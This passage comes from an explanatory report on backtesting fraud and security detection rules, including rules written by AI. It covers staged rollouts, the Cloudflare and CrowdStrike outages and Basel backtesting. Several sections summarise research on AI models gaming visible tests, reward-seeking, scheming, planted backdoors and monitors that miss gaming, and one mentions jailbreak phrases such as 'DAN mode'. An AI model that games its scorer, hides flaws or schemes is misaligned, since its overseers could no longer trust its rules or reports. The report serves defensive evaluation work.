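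High recall on a withheld attack family can also be misleading. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector of attempts to extract a chatbot's hidden instructions. When each of four attack families was withheld in turn, the detector still caught 99.98% of the attacks on average, with no false alarms. The detector may be excellent, but the four families all have the same goal and may be so similar that withholding one made little difference. Before treating such a result as evidence about new attacks, a team should check how much the withheld family has in common with the others.

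Conversely, a detector can miss attacks from a family it was trained on. In *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* (2026), the training data included 53 password-guessing attacks, but the model caught none of the 1,231 in the test data.

This method has two limitations for AI-written rules. The AI writes a new rule in each round, so the average result measures how well the AI generalises and may not apply to the rule the team finally adopts. The AI may also see attacks that came after the hidden one. In the email example, if the spring campaign were hidden, the AI would still see its autumn copy.

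A company with many rules can run a more direct test by removing every rule its staff or AI wrote in response to one attack family, then replaying that family's attacks against the rules that existed before it appeared. If those rules catch 30% of the attacks, that figure is an estimate of the company's protection on the day the family first appeared. The company can repeat the test for other families and average the results, but the number of families limits the precision of the average, just as the number of incidents limits precision for a single rule.

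### Altering past attacks

The next test changes one detail at a time in an attack that the rule catches. Filar and Bertiger (2025), of Sublime Security, describe a rule that ADÉ wrote to detect emails that hide JavaScript in an image file. The rule checks for an attached email containing such an image, encoded content with suspicious keywords, the recipient's address inside the file, and warning signs about the sender.

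A team could leave out the recipient's address, use a different encoding, or send the message from a long-established account. If the rule requires all four signs, any one of these changes might evade it. Replaying these variants shows which conditions the rule depends on, and the team can decide whether to make some of them optional. Loosening a condition may add false alarms, so the team should replay ordinary email again afterwards.

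Each altered copy must still work as an attack. If a change stops the script from running, a rule that doesn't flag the message hasn't missed an attack. Altering the attack and letting the usual software record it is also safer than editing the log directly, since an edited log may contain combinations that no real attack would produce.

Sublime Security estimates robustness without such a replay, using a program that analyses a rule's structure and scores it from 0 to 100. Conditions that describe behaviour raise the score, while fixed details such as internet addresses and file fingerprints lower it. The company considers a score above 68 a sign of a durable rule, and ADÉ's rules scored about as well as the experts'. The score doesn't test actual attempts at evasion, as Filar and Bertiger acknowledge, so a rule about behaviour could score well and still fail when an attacker changes one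 word. They say they are working on adding such tests.

A rule's catch rate on altered copies applies only to the kinds of changes the team tried. SIGMERGE's rules missed 12% of reworded commands in the test described earlier, but real attackers may make other changes, and those who learn which changes evade the rules will use them more often.

### Staging attacks in real traffic

A team can also stage an attack that the record lacks, as Cai and colleagues did for SIGMERGE, and add the resulting logs to its recorded traffic. A single replay then measures both detection and false alarms.

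The staged events must not stand out for irrelevant reasons. If they all come from a machine called "test-vm" or from one Saturday, an AI that sees them may write a rule that detects the machine or the day. The team should give the events ordinary names and times, and hide some staged attacks from the AI. In the CTI-REALM benchmark, Chakraborty and colleagues removed some identifying names from the logs, but the agents could query the same logs that the scorer later used. The agents' scores therefore apply to attacks whose traces they could study in advance.

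*From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule* (Maiorano, 2026) tests how well rules based on simulated attacks work on other attacks. Maiorano's program attacks an application and turns each successful attempt into a Sigma rule. It writes the rules from fixed templates, without a language model, so the results are only indirect evidence about AI-written rules. Maiorano tested the chatbot rules on prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests.

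| Test of the chatbot rules | Prompts that triggered a rule |
|---|---|
| First version, AdvBench | 0 of 50 |
| Revised version, AdvBench, simple test program | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Revised version, AdvBench, real log-search software | 15 of 50 (30%) |
| Revised version, HarmBench, real log-search software | 7 of 50 (14%) |
| Revised version, harmless prompts, real log-search software | 2 of 26 (7.7%) |

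The first version looked for phrases that people use to trick chatbots into ignoring their safety rules, such as "DAN mode". AdvBench contains plain requests, such as one for a guide to identity theft, which are arguably a different kind of attack. After seeing the first version fail, Maiorano added terms such as "identity theft" and "phishing", along with patterns that pair a verb with something harmful. AdvBench was then no longer a holdout, so the 14% on HarmBench is the less biased estimate. With 50 prompts, its 95% interval runs from about 7% to 26%.

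The false-alarm rate is even less certain, with an interval from about 1% to 25%. Like SIGMERGE's 7%, the measured rate is probably higher than it would be on ordinary cases, because Maiorano chose some prompts that resemble attacks, such as a question about the history of computer viruses.

The fall from 60% to 30% happened because the log-search program couldn't process a symbol that marks the edge of a word and treated capital and small letters as different. A team should replay a rule in the same software that will run it live. The conversion also broke all eight of Maiorano's rules for web attacks. Maiorano points out that they raised no false alarms on 50 harmless requests because they could no longer match anything. Replaying the original simulated attacks in the same software would have exposed the failure.

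In an earlier check, Maiorano built a log line from the first keyword of each of these rules, and every rule matched its line. Maiorano explains that this perfect score shows only that the test program works.

### Attack logs written by AI

Staging attacks is slow, so some teams want AI models to write the logs instead. In May 2026, Microsoft described several ways to do this. The model turns a description of an attack into log entries with details such as the program that ran, the program that started it and the full command. In the most successful version, one AI agent writes the entries, another criticises them and a third suggests improvements.

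To score realism, Microsoft compared the generated logs with real logs from simulated attacks and measured recall, the share of expected log entries that the generated logs matched. A language model judged the matches by program name, parent program and the meaning of the command. It matched loosely, so "forfiles.exe", a Windows tool, could match the full path "D:\Windows\System32\forfiles.exe" in a real entry.

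Detection rules often require a closer match than the judge did. Many rules look for a program path ending in "\forfiles.exe", including the backslash. Such a rule would catch the real event and miss the synthetic one, although the judge counted them as the same. Recall also doesn't penalize invented entries, so a model could produce every expected entry along with hundreds that no real attack would leave, and still score 100%. Microsoft acknowledges that logs from the three-agent method differ noticeably from real ones in paths, command details and service names, which limits their use for testing detection rules.

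Using the same model to write both the rule and the logs adds another risk, because both may rest on the same wrong assumption. Suppose the model writes a rule that detects misuse of forfiles only when a Windows command prompt is launched, then generates 100 attack logs that all include one. The rule catches every attack, but the logs are little better than a single test case because they all repeat the same assumption. In Microsoft's example, the attackers passed the output to Python. If a real attacker did that without a command prompt, the rule would miss the attack.

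Using another company's model to write the logs may help, but both models may have learned from the same public reports. A better check is to generate logs for an attack the team has already recorded and run its existing rules on both versions. If a rule catches the real attack but misses the synthetic one, or the reverse, the synthetic logs aren't accurate enough to test that kind of rule. Even accurate synthetic logs are best used to reject weak rules before the team stages an attack. Microsoft likewise presents synthetic logs as a complement to laboratory tests.

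### Market conditions missing from a trading record

The record used to test a trading strategy may lack some market conditions, and a strategy tested only while prices rose may fail when they drop. Li, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, found that many tests of AI trading agents covered less than a year and fewer than ten stocks. Their testing system, FINSABER, covers two decades and more than 100 stocks, including companies that have since been delisted.

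Li and colleagues first repeated a published six-month test of an agent called FinMem. The published Sharpe ratio on Tesla shares was 2.68, but they got 0.93 with one model and 0.40 with another. Both results still beat holding the shares, which lost money. Over the longer period, FinMem's ratio on Tesla was 0.64, almost the same as the 0.63 for holding. On Netflix it was 0.29, compared with 0.62 for holding.

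Choosing stocks at random removed the advantage. Across 91 stocks, holding the stocks gave an average Sharpe ratio of 0.32, compared with 0.09 for a second agent, FinAgent, and −0.25 for FinMem. The agents' models may have memorized data from parts of the period, but that should have improved their results.

Li and colleagues then grouped the results by calendar year. They counted a year as rising if the S&P 500 gained at least 20% and as falling if it lost at least 20%.

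| Average Sharpe ratio | Rising years | Falling years |
|---|---|---|
| Buying and holding | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

The agents were too cautious in rising markets, where they missed gains, and took too much risk in falling ones. An overall average would hide this difference. Making an agent bolder or more cautious in all markets to fix one problem would probably make the other worse.

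The results for falling years are less certain. The S&P 500 lost about 38% in 2008 and almost exactly 20% in 2022, and no other year in the test came close. Testing many stocks adds little independent evidence about falling markets, because most stocks fall together in a crash. The agents also ran on models from the GPT-4o generation, and newer models may do better. But tests of newer models on the same two decades will include the same one or two falling years, and those models will have been trained on text about both.

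## Opponents and AI authors who know the test

The attacks in a historical record also depend on the rules in force at the time. If a shop didn't limit payment size last year, thieves had no reason to keep their purchases small, so last year's thefts are poor evidence of how thieves would act under a limit. An AI author can also adapt its rules to the backtest if it knows how the team will score them.

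### Why past behaviour depends on past rules

Economists ran into this problem when they used statistical models to compare government policies. Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, argued that people act partly on the policy they expect, so changing the policy changes the behaviour that the model measured. For example, when prices rise faster than sellers expect, sellers mistake part of the general rise for stronger demand for their own goods and produce more. A model fitted to such years shows a stable link between extra inflation and extra output. But if a government permanently raised inflation, sellers would come to expect it and the extra output would disappear. Lucas concluded that a good fit to past data may support short-term forecasts but doesn't validate comparisons between policies. Backtesting a new rule also compares policies, so it has the same limitation.

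*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models the response to a rule as a game. One player publishes a rule. The other player knows the rule and can alter a case before the rule is applied, at a cost that depends on the change. This second player makes the least costly change that gets the case accepted, provided it costs less than acceptance is worth. For example, the number of books in a home predicts a child's success at school, but if a school admitted pupils on that basis, parents could buy books that nobody reads.

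Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give a more general account. Let D(θ) be the mix of cases that arises when rule θ is in force, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss from applying θ to case Z. A backtest of a new rule on an old record estimates

E[ℓ(Z; θ_new)] with Z drawn from D(θ_old)

but the loss that the team will actually bear is

E[ℓ(Z; θ_new)] with Z drawn from D(θ_new)

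A longer record makes the first estimate more precise without bringing it any closer to the second.

A long record also tends to cover several versions of a rule. Long and Evans (2026), in *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories*, traced the histories of 6,859 public detection rules. About 56% had changed their detection logic at least once, and between a quarter and a third had alternated between widening coverage and reducing false alarms. The record should therefore list which version of each rule was in force on each date.

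### A $500 limit

Suppose a shop has 200 frauds in a month, 150 of $900 each and 50 of $200 each. An AI author proposes a rule that blocks every payment over $500. In the replay, the rule stops all 150 large frauds but also blocks 1,000 legitimate payments, each worth $20 in profit. The table compares this result with what might happen once the thieves notice that payments of $499 go through.

| | Fraud loss | Profit lost on blocked customers | Total |
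|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | $145,000 | $0 | $145,000 |
| The rule, according to the replay | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 |
| The rule, if each large fraud becomes one $499 payment | $84,850 | $20,000 | $104,850 |
| The rule, if each large fraud becomes two $499 payments | $159,700 | $20,000 | $179,700 |

In the replay, the rule saves $115,000 a month. If each thief makes one $499 payment, the actual saving is about $40,000. If each makes two, the shop loses about $35,000 more than it did without the rule. In both cases the rule's recall falls from 75% to zero, and it still turns away 1,000 honest customers. The rule breaks even at about 1.5 payments per thief.

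If the team runs another backtest a month later, the new record will be full of fraud at $499. The AI author might propose a limit of $450, which would again do very well in the replay, and the thieves would move to $449. Perdomo and colleagues prove that such a cycle of revisions settles if small changes to the rule cause only small changes in behaviour and the loss function is smooth and strongly convex. If any of these conditions fails, the cycle may never settle. A hard limit isn't smooth, because lowering it from $500 to $498 changes the decision on every $499 payment. Even when the cycle does settle, the final rule may not be the best one available.

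Good accuracy on the newest data can also mislead. A bank that expects an applicant to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely, and the forecast then looks correct. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that accurate forecasts are always possible, no matter how much they influence events, but are often undesirable.

### Evading public detection rules

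When a rule is public, opponents can run their own tests before they attack. Uetz, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *You Cannot Escape Me*, measured how much this could help opponents. They examined 292 expert-written Sigma rules from the public collection as of February 2021, all of which look for malicious activity when programs start on Windows. For each rule, they tried to carry out the action it describes, checked that the rule matched, and then looked for a way to do the same thing without triggering it. They fully evaded 110 rules and partly evaded another 19, or 44% in total. Another 51 rules might be open to evasion, but the researchers couldn't confirm it.

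A replay containing only the usual form of each attack would have given all 129 of these rules perfect recall. It would have been more useful for another 12 rules, which failed to detect what they were written to detect.

Uetz and colleagues consider it practically impossible to rewrite the rules to cover every variation. They instead built a second detector that looks for events that resemble a rule's target but don't trigger the rule. On four weeks of logs from an organisation with more than 50,000 users, it caught 70% of 512 evasions with no false alarms. But they had designed those evasions to get past the rules, and an opponent who knew about the detector could test against it too. Filar and Bertiger try to anticipate evasion of AI-written email rules with a structural score, but an AI author that knew the formula could write rules to score well on it.

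### Corruption of the record

An opponent who expects a company to test rules on its own records can try to influence those records. Suppose a rule flags 40 frauds and 10 legitimate payments, a precision of 80%. If the opponent has also made 150 harmless payments that resemble the frauds, the replay counts them as false alarms and precision falls to 20%. The team might then reject a good rule or add an exception that the opponent can use later.

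Grouping related events, as described for repeated attacks, limits the damage. If the 150 payments came from three linked accounts, they would count as three cases and the precision would be about 75%. The team can also rerun the backtest leaving out one source at a time, such as an account or a person who files many reports. If leaving out a source changes the score a lot, someone should investigate that source before changing the rule. Neither check works well when the planted cases come from many sources with no visible connection, although such a campaign is harder for the opponent to run. The team can compare the rest of the record with a small set of cases that the company's own investigators have verified.

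### Overfitting, gaming and dormant flaws

A rule from an AI author can pass a backtest and fail in use for three quite different reasons.

| Problem | How the rule gets its good score | Would sealed cases from the same record reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest overfitting | It fits accidents of the cases the author saw | Usually |
| Exploiting the scorer | The author uses its knowledge of the test, for example by listing the test cases in the rule | Usually, if the author can't read them |
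| Dormant flaw | It works properly on every recorded case and misbehaves on cases the record lacks | No |

Scores alone often can't distinguish overfitting from exploitation. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 programming projects, with visible tests of single features and hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents came close to full marks on the visible tests, but one of them, Claude Code, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. Longer searches did not reliably close the gap.

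Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as a measure of gaming. *SpecBench* includes some clear cases, such as a 2,900-line "compiler" that had memorized the test inputs. In other cases the features worked separately but not together, which could be ordinary bad engineering. *Countdown-Code* (2026) is stricter and does not treat failing hidden tests after passing visible ones as evidence of gaming in itself. It used a monitor to examine each solution for signs of an exploit.

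A fraud team should reject the rule either way, but it needs more varied data if the cause was overfitting and has reason to recheck the author's other rules if it was an exploit.

### How often models game a visible test

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed the ambiguity by altering the tests of existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told the models to follow the instructions, so any pass meant the model had gamed the test. When one expected value in the tests was wrong, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks set in large software projects, but only 2.9% of those that required a single short program.

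If a fraud record labels an obvious fraud as legitimate, an honest AI author would report that the label looks wrong. An author that only tries to raise its score might instead add an exception for that payment. If an opponent had planted the label, the exception would give them a way around the rule.

Working conditions greatly affected how often the models gamed the tests. On short programs with contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed 92% of tasks under loosely worded instructions and 1% when told to stop and explain any flawed test. Under the same strict instructions, o3 still gamed 33%. On large projects, an option to hand the task to a human cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% but reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less. Allowing several attempts with feedback raised the average rate from 33% to 38%. An AI that revises its rule after each replay gets the same kind of feedback.

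Newer models have since replaced most of those tested on impossible tasks, which leave a model no honest way to pass. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. Exploit rates ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Simple changes to the test environment cut exploits by 87.7% without reducing task success. Models with rates near zero on the standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions, so an AI author that behaves well when writing easy rules may not do so when writing difficult ones.

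Gaming a test can be part of a wider tendency called reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who wanted honesty, and the other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a task they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

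A late version of o3 broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% when they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. Neither version had received safety training, so these rates don't describe released models. But the wider gap in the later version suggests that reinforcement learning can strengthen a model's tendency to do what the grader rewards.

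In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary for OpenAI's alignment blog, the same researchers warn that a good score then no longer distinguishes well-aligned models from those that will behave badly elsewhere. For rule-writing, this means an author trying to stop fraud and one trying to get a high backtest score may write the same rule wherever the backtest is accurate. Their rules would differ where the backtest has a gap, and the team can't see the difference there.

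### Flaws that stay hidden during the test

A dormant flaw may be accidental, such as a badly written exemption for a type of customer missing from the historical data, or it may be deliberate. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that whoever trains a model can plant a flaw that no practical amount of input-output testing will find. The proof applies to trained models, which are much harder to inspect than a short written rule.

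An AI author might plant such a flaw for its own reasons. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that leading models in controlled tests behaved in ways consistent with scheming, which means pretending to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda. This evidence concerns models in general and doesn't show that any AI author has sabotaged a rule. An outsider could also introduce a flaw, because an AI that writes rules from suspicious emails or web pages reads text that attackers wrote.

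### Sealed data and independent testers

Sealing the test data is the most direct defence against gaming. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the models almost never gamed them successfully, but they also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only restored performance on ordinary tasks and stopped the models from editing the tests, but not from writing special cases for them. A team can combine the two approaches by giving the AI author read-only access to the historical data it works with and keeping a separate sealed holdout, which the team should regularly refresh with newly labelled cases.

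The team can also check whether the AI author has seen the sealed data. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) plants markers that show when an agent has opened test files or solutions it was supposed to leave alone. In a fraud record, the marker could be an invented payment with a unique reference number. Finding that number in the author's notes would prove access, but its absence proves little, and the paper treats its measured rates as a lower bound.

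The author also shouldn't run or edit the scoring program. A separate team, or at least a separate account and model, should choose the cases, run the replay and report the results. The tester can combine conditions that the author saw only one at a time, as *SpecBench* does in its hidden tests. But AI testers can miss gaming. In *ImpossibleBench*, language models used as monitors caught 86–89% of it on short programs and only 42–65% on large projects. An independent tester using the same record is also no more likely to notice a dormant flaw, unless someone reads the rule.

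### Rules that people can read in full

Zhong and colleagues found four ways of gaming tests: editing them, redefining what counts as equal, keeping a hidden count of earlier calls, and writing special cases for known inputs. Authors can't redefine equality or keep hidden counts in a rule language that has no way to define functions or store data. They can still write special cases, but these appear in the text as particular cards, addresses or dates, which a reader can question.

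This only works if the rule is short and contains all its logic. Sublime Security's language lets a rule call trained models for tasks such as language analysis and image recognition. Filar and Bertiger argue that this helps rules describe behaviour instead of fixed text, which should make them harder to evade. But a person who reads such a rule still doesn't know what the models it calls will do, and the proof about undetectable flaws applies to models of that kind.

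### Reviewing conditions that never fired

Human review is most valuable for the parts of a rule that the replay didn't test. Long and Evans compare versions of a rule by breaking them into single conditions, each with a field, an operator and a value, such as "amount", "greater than" and "500". A team can use the same breakdown to count how many cases met each condition and how many decisions would change without it.

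Suppose a fraud rule has 12 conditions, and a replay of 2 million payments shows that nine of them changed at least one decision. Two others never came true. The remaining one came true 4,000 times but made no difference, because another condition had already decided those cases. The reviewer should ask what each of these three conditions is for, and the team should delete any that nobody can explain. If a condition has a purpose, such as handling a year-end sale, the reviewer should make up a case that meets it, check the decision and record the reason for keeping the condition. A condition that every case met needs the same treatment, because the replay never tested what happens when it is false. Exemptions need the most care, since a faulty one lets bad cases through without an alert.

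The review can still miss a flaw that appears only when several conditions are true at once. Twelve yes-or-no conditions have 4,096 possible combinations, and a record may contain only a few dozen of them. Prose policies are even harder to review because they don't divide neatly into conditions. A rough substitute is to have the enforcing model cite the rules behind its decisions, as in the Bluesky tests, and to review by hand the rules it never cites.

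### Adding the opponent's costs to the replay

A team can allow for outside opponents by estimating what it would cost them to get around the rule. For each fraud the rule caught, the team looks for the cheapest change that would get the payment through. If the thief would still profit after that change, the test counts the fraud as missed. The $500 limit does badly on this test, because a thief who wanted $900 of goods can still get $499 worth. A rule that caught only 90 of the 200 frauds would be a better choice if evading it cost more than the payment was worth.

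Hardt and colleagues tried this idea on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network. A spammer can't easily remove a link to a malicious site, for example, because the message then loses its purpose. Their method classified reviews more accurately than a standard classifier, even when spammers did little gaming and the estimates of how hard it is to change a message were substantially wrong.

As with altered attacks, the test covers only the changes that the team thought of. A team also can't expect to compute the best possible rule, since Hardt and colleagues show that even approximating it is intractable for general cost functions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, under a standard complexity assumption, it is also hard to find a rule that is merely better than its close neighbours. Checking a given rule against a list of possible changes is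 much easier.

### Whether to keep rules secret

Uetz and colleagues think the main risk of public rules is that opponents can test an attack in advance. Secrecy makes this harder, because thieves who don't know a payment limit would have to find it by trial and error, and their failed attempts might expose them.

But Hardt and colleagues point out that secret rules leak and that outsiders can often work them out from the decisions. Secrecy also means that fewer outsiders can check the rules. For example, Uetz and colleagues reported faults in the public rules they examined, and the maintainers fixed four rules as a result.

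Secrecy can also make responses harder to predict. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, define the "price of opacity" as

err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

where f is the real rule, f̂ is people's guess at it, and each term is the rule's error rate when people respond to the version named second. A positive value means that secrecy causes extra mistakes. Suppose a lender sets a secret minimum credit score of 650, expecting good applicants to raise their scores to meet it. If they believe the minimum is 640, many will stop there, and the lender will refuse people who would have repaid. In experiments with loan data, the price was sometimes large, and secrecy did particular harm to applicants with few social connections to learn from. The price can also be negative, in which case secrecy helps.

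Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, studied people who can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past rules instead. In some settings, the worst-case number of mistakes grows by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how slowly people forget old rules. If γ is 0.9, the factor is ten. Lucas likewise thought governments had to explain their policies to be able to forecast people's responses.

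These arguments are stronger for loans and content policies than for fraud detection. Honest people need to know what a loan rule or content policy requires, whereas a shop loses nothing if a thief guesses its fraud rule wrong. A platform can publish what it forbids and keep the exact signals and limits private. It should still run the cost-based test as if opponents knew the whole rule, because they may eventually work it out.

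## Trial runs and monitoring after the backtest

A rule that has passed every test has still never run on the live system. It may be too slow there, receive its data in a different form, or provoke reactions that don't appear in the historical data. Teams therefore introduce a rule in stages to limit the damage a fault can do before someone notices it.

### From shadow run to full use

The first step is a shadow run, which applies the rule to live data without enforcing it. Suppose a fraud rule uses the number of past disputes on a card. The historical record contains that number for every payment, but the live database might take two seconds to return it when the payment system waits only one. The rule would then have to run without the number, and a backtest wouldn't reveal the problem. A shadow run also covers events that happened after the AI wrote the rule, so the AI can't have remembered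 them. But it can't show how customers and thieves would react to the rule, because it doesn't block any payments.

To see how people react to the rule, the team enforces it on a small random share of customers, such as 5%, and compares them with the rest. In a shadow run of the $500 payment limit from the previous section, thieves would keep making $900 purchases, but once the team enforced the limit, $499 payments would start to appear among the 5%. The team could also see, among the other 95%, what happened to payments that the rule would have blocked.

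A small trial can also make a rule look better than it is. A thief whose payment fails may open a new account, and if the trial covers 5% of accounts, the new one has a 95% chance of falling outside it. The fraud then counts against the comparison group, and the rule appears to have prevented a loss that it only moved. Putting accounts that share a card, device or address in the same group reduces this error.

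The team then extends the rule to more machines or customers in stages, which can expose faults that affect only a few of them. If a rule crashes one machine in 1,000, a stage of 100 machines has about a 10% chance of including at least one crash, and a stage of 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Each stage also has to last long enough to include events such as the weekly backup.

Before the first step, the team should decide what would make it withdraw the rule and who may do so, then rehearse the withdrawal. Withdrawing a rule doesn't reverse its past decisions, so the system should also record every payment the rule refused or post it removed.

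### Cloudflare, July 2019

Even a shadow run can do damage, because the system still has to execute the rule. On 2 July 2019 Cloudflare, which carries and filters traffic for other companies' websites, released a firewall rule against attacks that plant scripts in web pages. According to the company's own account, *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019), the rule was in "simulate" mode, so it blocked nothing. But it contained a text pattern that could take an enormous amount of computation to match, and it exhausted the processors handling web traffic across Cloudflare's network. Traffic fell by about 80%, and the outage lasted 27 minutes.

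The core of the pattern looks for any text, then any more text, then an equals sign, then any text. The matching software may have to try many ways of dividing the characters between the first two parts. Graham-Cumming counts 23 steps to match "x=x", 33 with two x's after the equals sign, 45 with three and 555 with twenty. These counts fit the formula

steps = n² + 7n + 15

where n is the number of x's after the sign. At that rate, 1,000 of them would take about a million steps.

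Cloudflare had tested the rule by sending a huge collection of requests through the firewall, some that it should block and some that it should allow. The rule passed. The tests ran in the production engine but didn't expose the fault, because they didn't measure processor use and took no longer to run than before. A replay of ordinary traffic that measured processor time for each request probably would have exposed it, since ordinary traffic set off the first alarm within three minutes.

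Cloudflare released its other software in stages, first to a site that carried only its own employees' traffic, then to a site with some non-paying customers, and then to three "canary" sites that also served paying customers. Firewall rules skipped these stages so that the company could respond quickly to new attacks. This change wasn't urgent, but the distribution system still delivered the rule worldwide in seconds.

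Withdrawing the rule took much longer. The rollback plan required two complete builds of the firewall, and staff couldn't log in to their internal tools because the login service depended on the network that had failed. They ended the outage by switching off the whole firewall, which left customers without its protection for 45 minutes. A rehearsal with the login service switched off would have revealed the login problem. Cloudflare then planned to measure processor use in its tests and to release rules in stages, except during active attacks.

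### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon software protects computers against attacks, and the company regularly sends it new detection rules. On 19 July 2024, a faulty update made more than 8 million Windows systems restart repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the definition for this type of rule, which listed 21 inputs, and the software on customers' computers, which supplied only 20. Earlier rules of this type accepted any value for the 21st input, so the software never had to read it. One of the rules in the July update required a particular value, so the software tried to read an input that didn't exist, and Windows crashed.

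The company's validation program had approved the rule because it checked the rule against the definition, which listed 21 inputs. Engineers had also stress-tested this type of rule, but with a test rule that accepted any value.

In this case, replaying a single relevant event in the production engine would have exposed the fault, because the software crashed the first time it applied the new rule to such an event. A replay in separate analysis software that supplied all 21 inputs would have missed the fault, and so would a replay of the earlier rules.

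CrowdStrike now tests every new rule instead of relying on the test of the rule's type. It releases rules to successive groups of computers and waits between groups to collect measurements. Customers can also choose when to receive updates. These changes matter because a computer that keeps restarting may not be able to download a correction. Getting about 99% of the Windows installations back online took until 29 July, ten days after the update.

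### Comparing live results with the forecast

The backtest should give the team a forecast to check against live results. Suppose the replay averaged 12 alerts a day, or 84 a week, and 140 arrive in the first live week. If alerts arrive independently and at a steady rate, the weekly number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. The gap in standard deviations is

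(140 − 84) / √84 ≈ 6.1

A week with 140 or more alerts would occur by chance less than once in 50 million weeks. But the forecast is also uncertain. If it came from 168 alerts in 14 days, its standard error is √168 / 2, or about 6.5 alerts a week. Allowing for both sources of error reduces the gap to 5 standard deviations, which is still far too large to be chance.

Clustering can change the conclusion, because a single phishing campaign or faulty server may set off dozens of alerts. If the weekly counts in a long replay had a standard deviation of 25, a week with 140 alerts would be only 2.2 standard deviations above the average, and might just be a bad week. The team should therefore use the variation in its own weekly counts if it has enough weeks of data.

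To find the cause of a gap, the team can replay the live week. If the replay also produces 140 alerts, the traffic has changed since the backtest, perhaps because of a new campaign or new software. If it produces about 84, the live system is handling the same events differently, which suggests a fault in the data or the software. The team should run the same check when too few alerts arrive. A count of 40, almost 5 standard deviations below the forecast, may mean that a log source has stopped working.

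A rule can produce the predicted number of alerts and still perform much worse than expected, for example if the backtest predicted that 60 of the 84 alerts would be real and reviewers find that only 30 are.

### The Basel traffic-light test

Banks have long had to compare forecasts with results in this way. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, introduced its test in *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996). Each day, a bank's risk model estimates a trading loss that the bank should exceed on only 1% of days. A day with a larger loss is called an exception. An accurate model should average 2.5 exceptions over 250 trading days, which is about a year.

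The current rules in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach* assign a model to a zone based on its number of exceptions, and the zone affects a multiplier used to set the bank's required capital. The multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone (up to four exceptions), 1.70 to 1.92 in the amber zone (five to nine) and 2.00 in the red zone (ten or more), where supervisors may also forbid the bank to use the model.

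The table shows how often models of different quality would fall in each zone, based on probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

| True share of days with an exception | Green (0–4) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate model) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
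| 5% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A model that produces exceptions at twice the intended rate still has a 44% chance of a green result. A stricter limit would catch more of these models but would also reject more of the accurate ones. The Basel Committee therefore decided against a single pass mark. When a result is in the amber zone, supervisors are supposed to ask the bank for more information before acting.

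A security team can apply the same test to alerts by forecasting a daily alert count that the rule should exceed on only 1% of days. The team doesn't have to wait a year, because the Committee's probability cut-offs can be applied to a shorter period. After 60 days, the amber zone would begin at two exceptions and the red zone at five. Exceptions that all come from one campaign are weaker evidence than unrelated ones.

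The banking rules also prevent some easy ways of improving the result. If the bank can't calculate a day's loss or forecast, that day counts as an exception. The bank must document and explain every exception. It makes two counts of exceptions, one using its actual profits and losses and one using what they would have been if it had kept the previous day's positions, and the larger count applies.

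### When to review a live rule

Many rules need changes after release. About 56% of the public detection rules that Long and Evans traced changed, with a median of two revisions to their logic. The median time to the first revision was 60 days in the community-run Sigma collection and 148 days in the collection from Splunk, which sells log-analysis software. In each collection, just over 30% of the rules with at least three years of history changed more than two years after they were created.

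Long and Evans used GPT-5 to classify the reason for each revision.

| Reason for the revision | Sigma | Splunk |
|---|---|---|
| Catch more attacks | 41.3% | 35.9% |
| Reduce false alarms | 30.2% | 18.0% |
| Both | 12.0% | 11.4% |
| Unclear from the text | 16.5% | 34.6% |

In Sigma, successive revisions to reduce false alarms came a median of 32 days apart, compared with 125 days for those to catch more attacks. This is probably because false alarms show up soon after release, while new threats take longer to emerge. But a rule can run for years before a problem prompts a change. One Splunk rule for detecting attackers who move between computers went ten quarters without a revision. Its maintainers then added an exception for a software-deployment tool that was causing false alarms.

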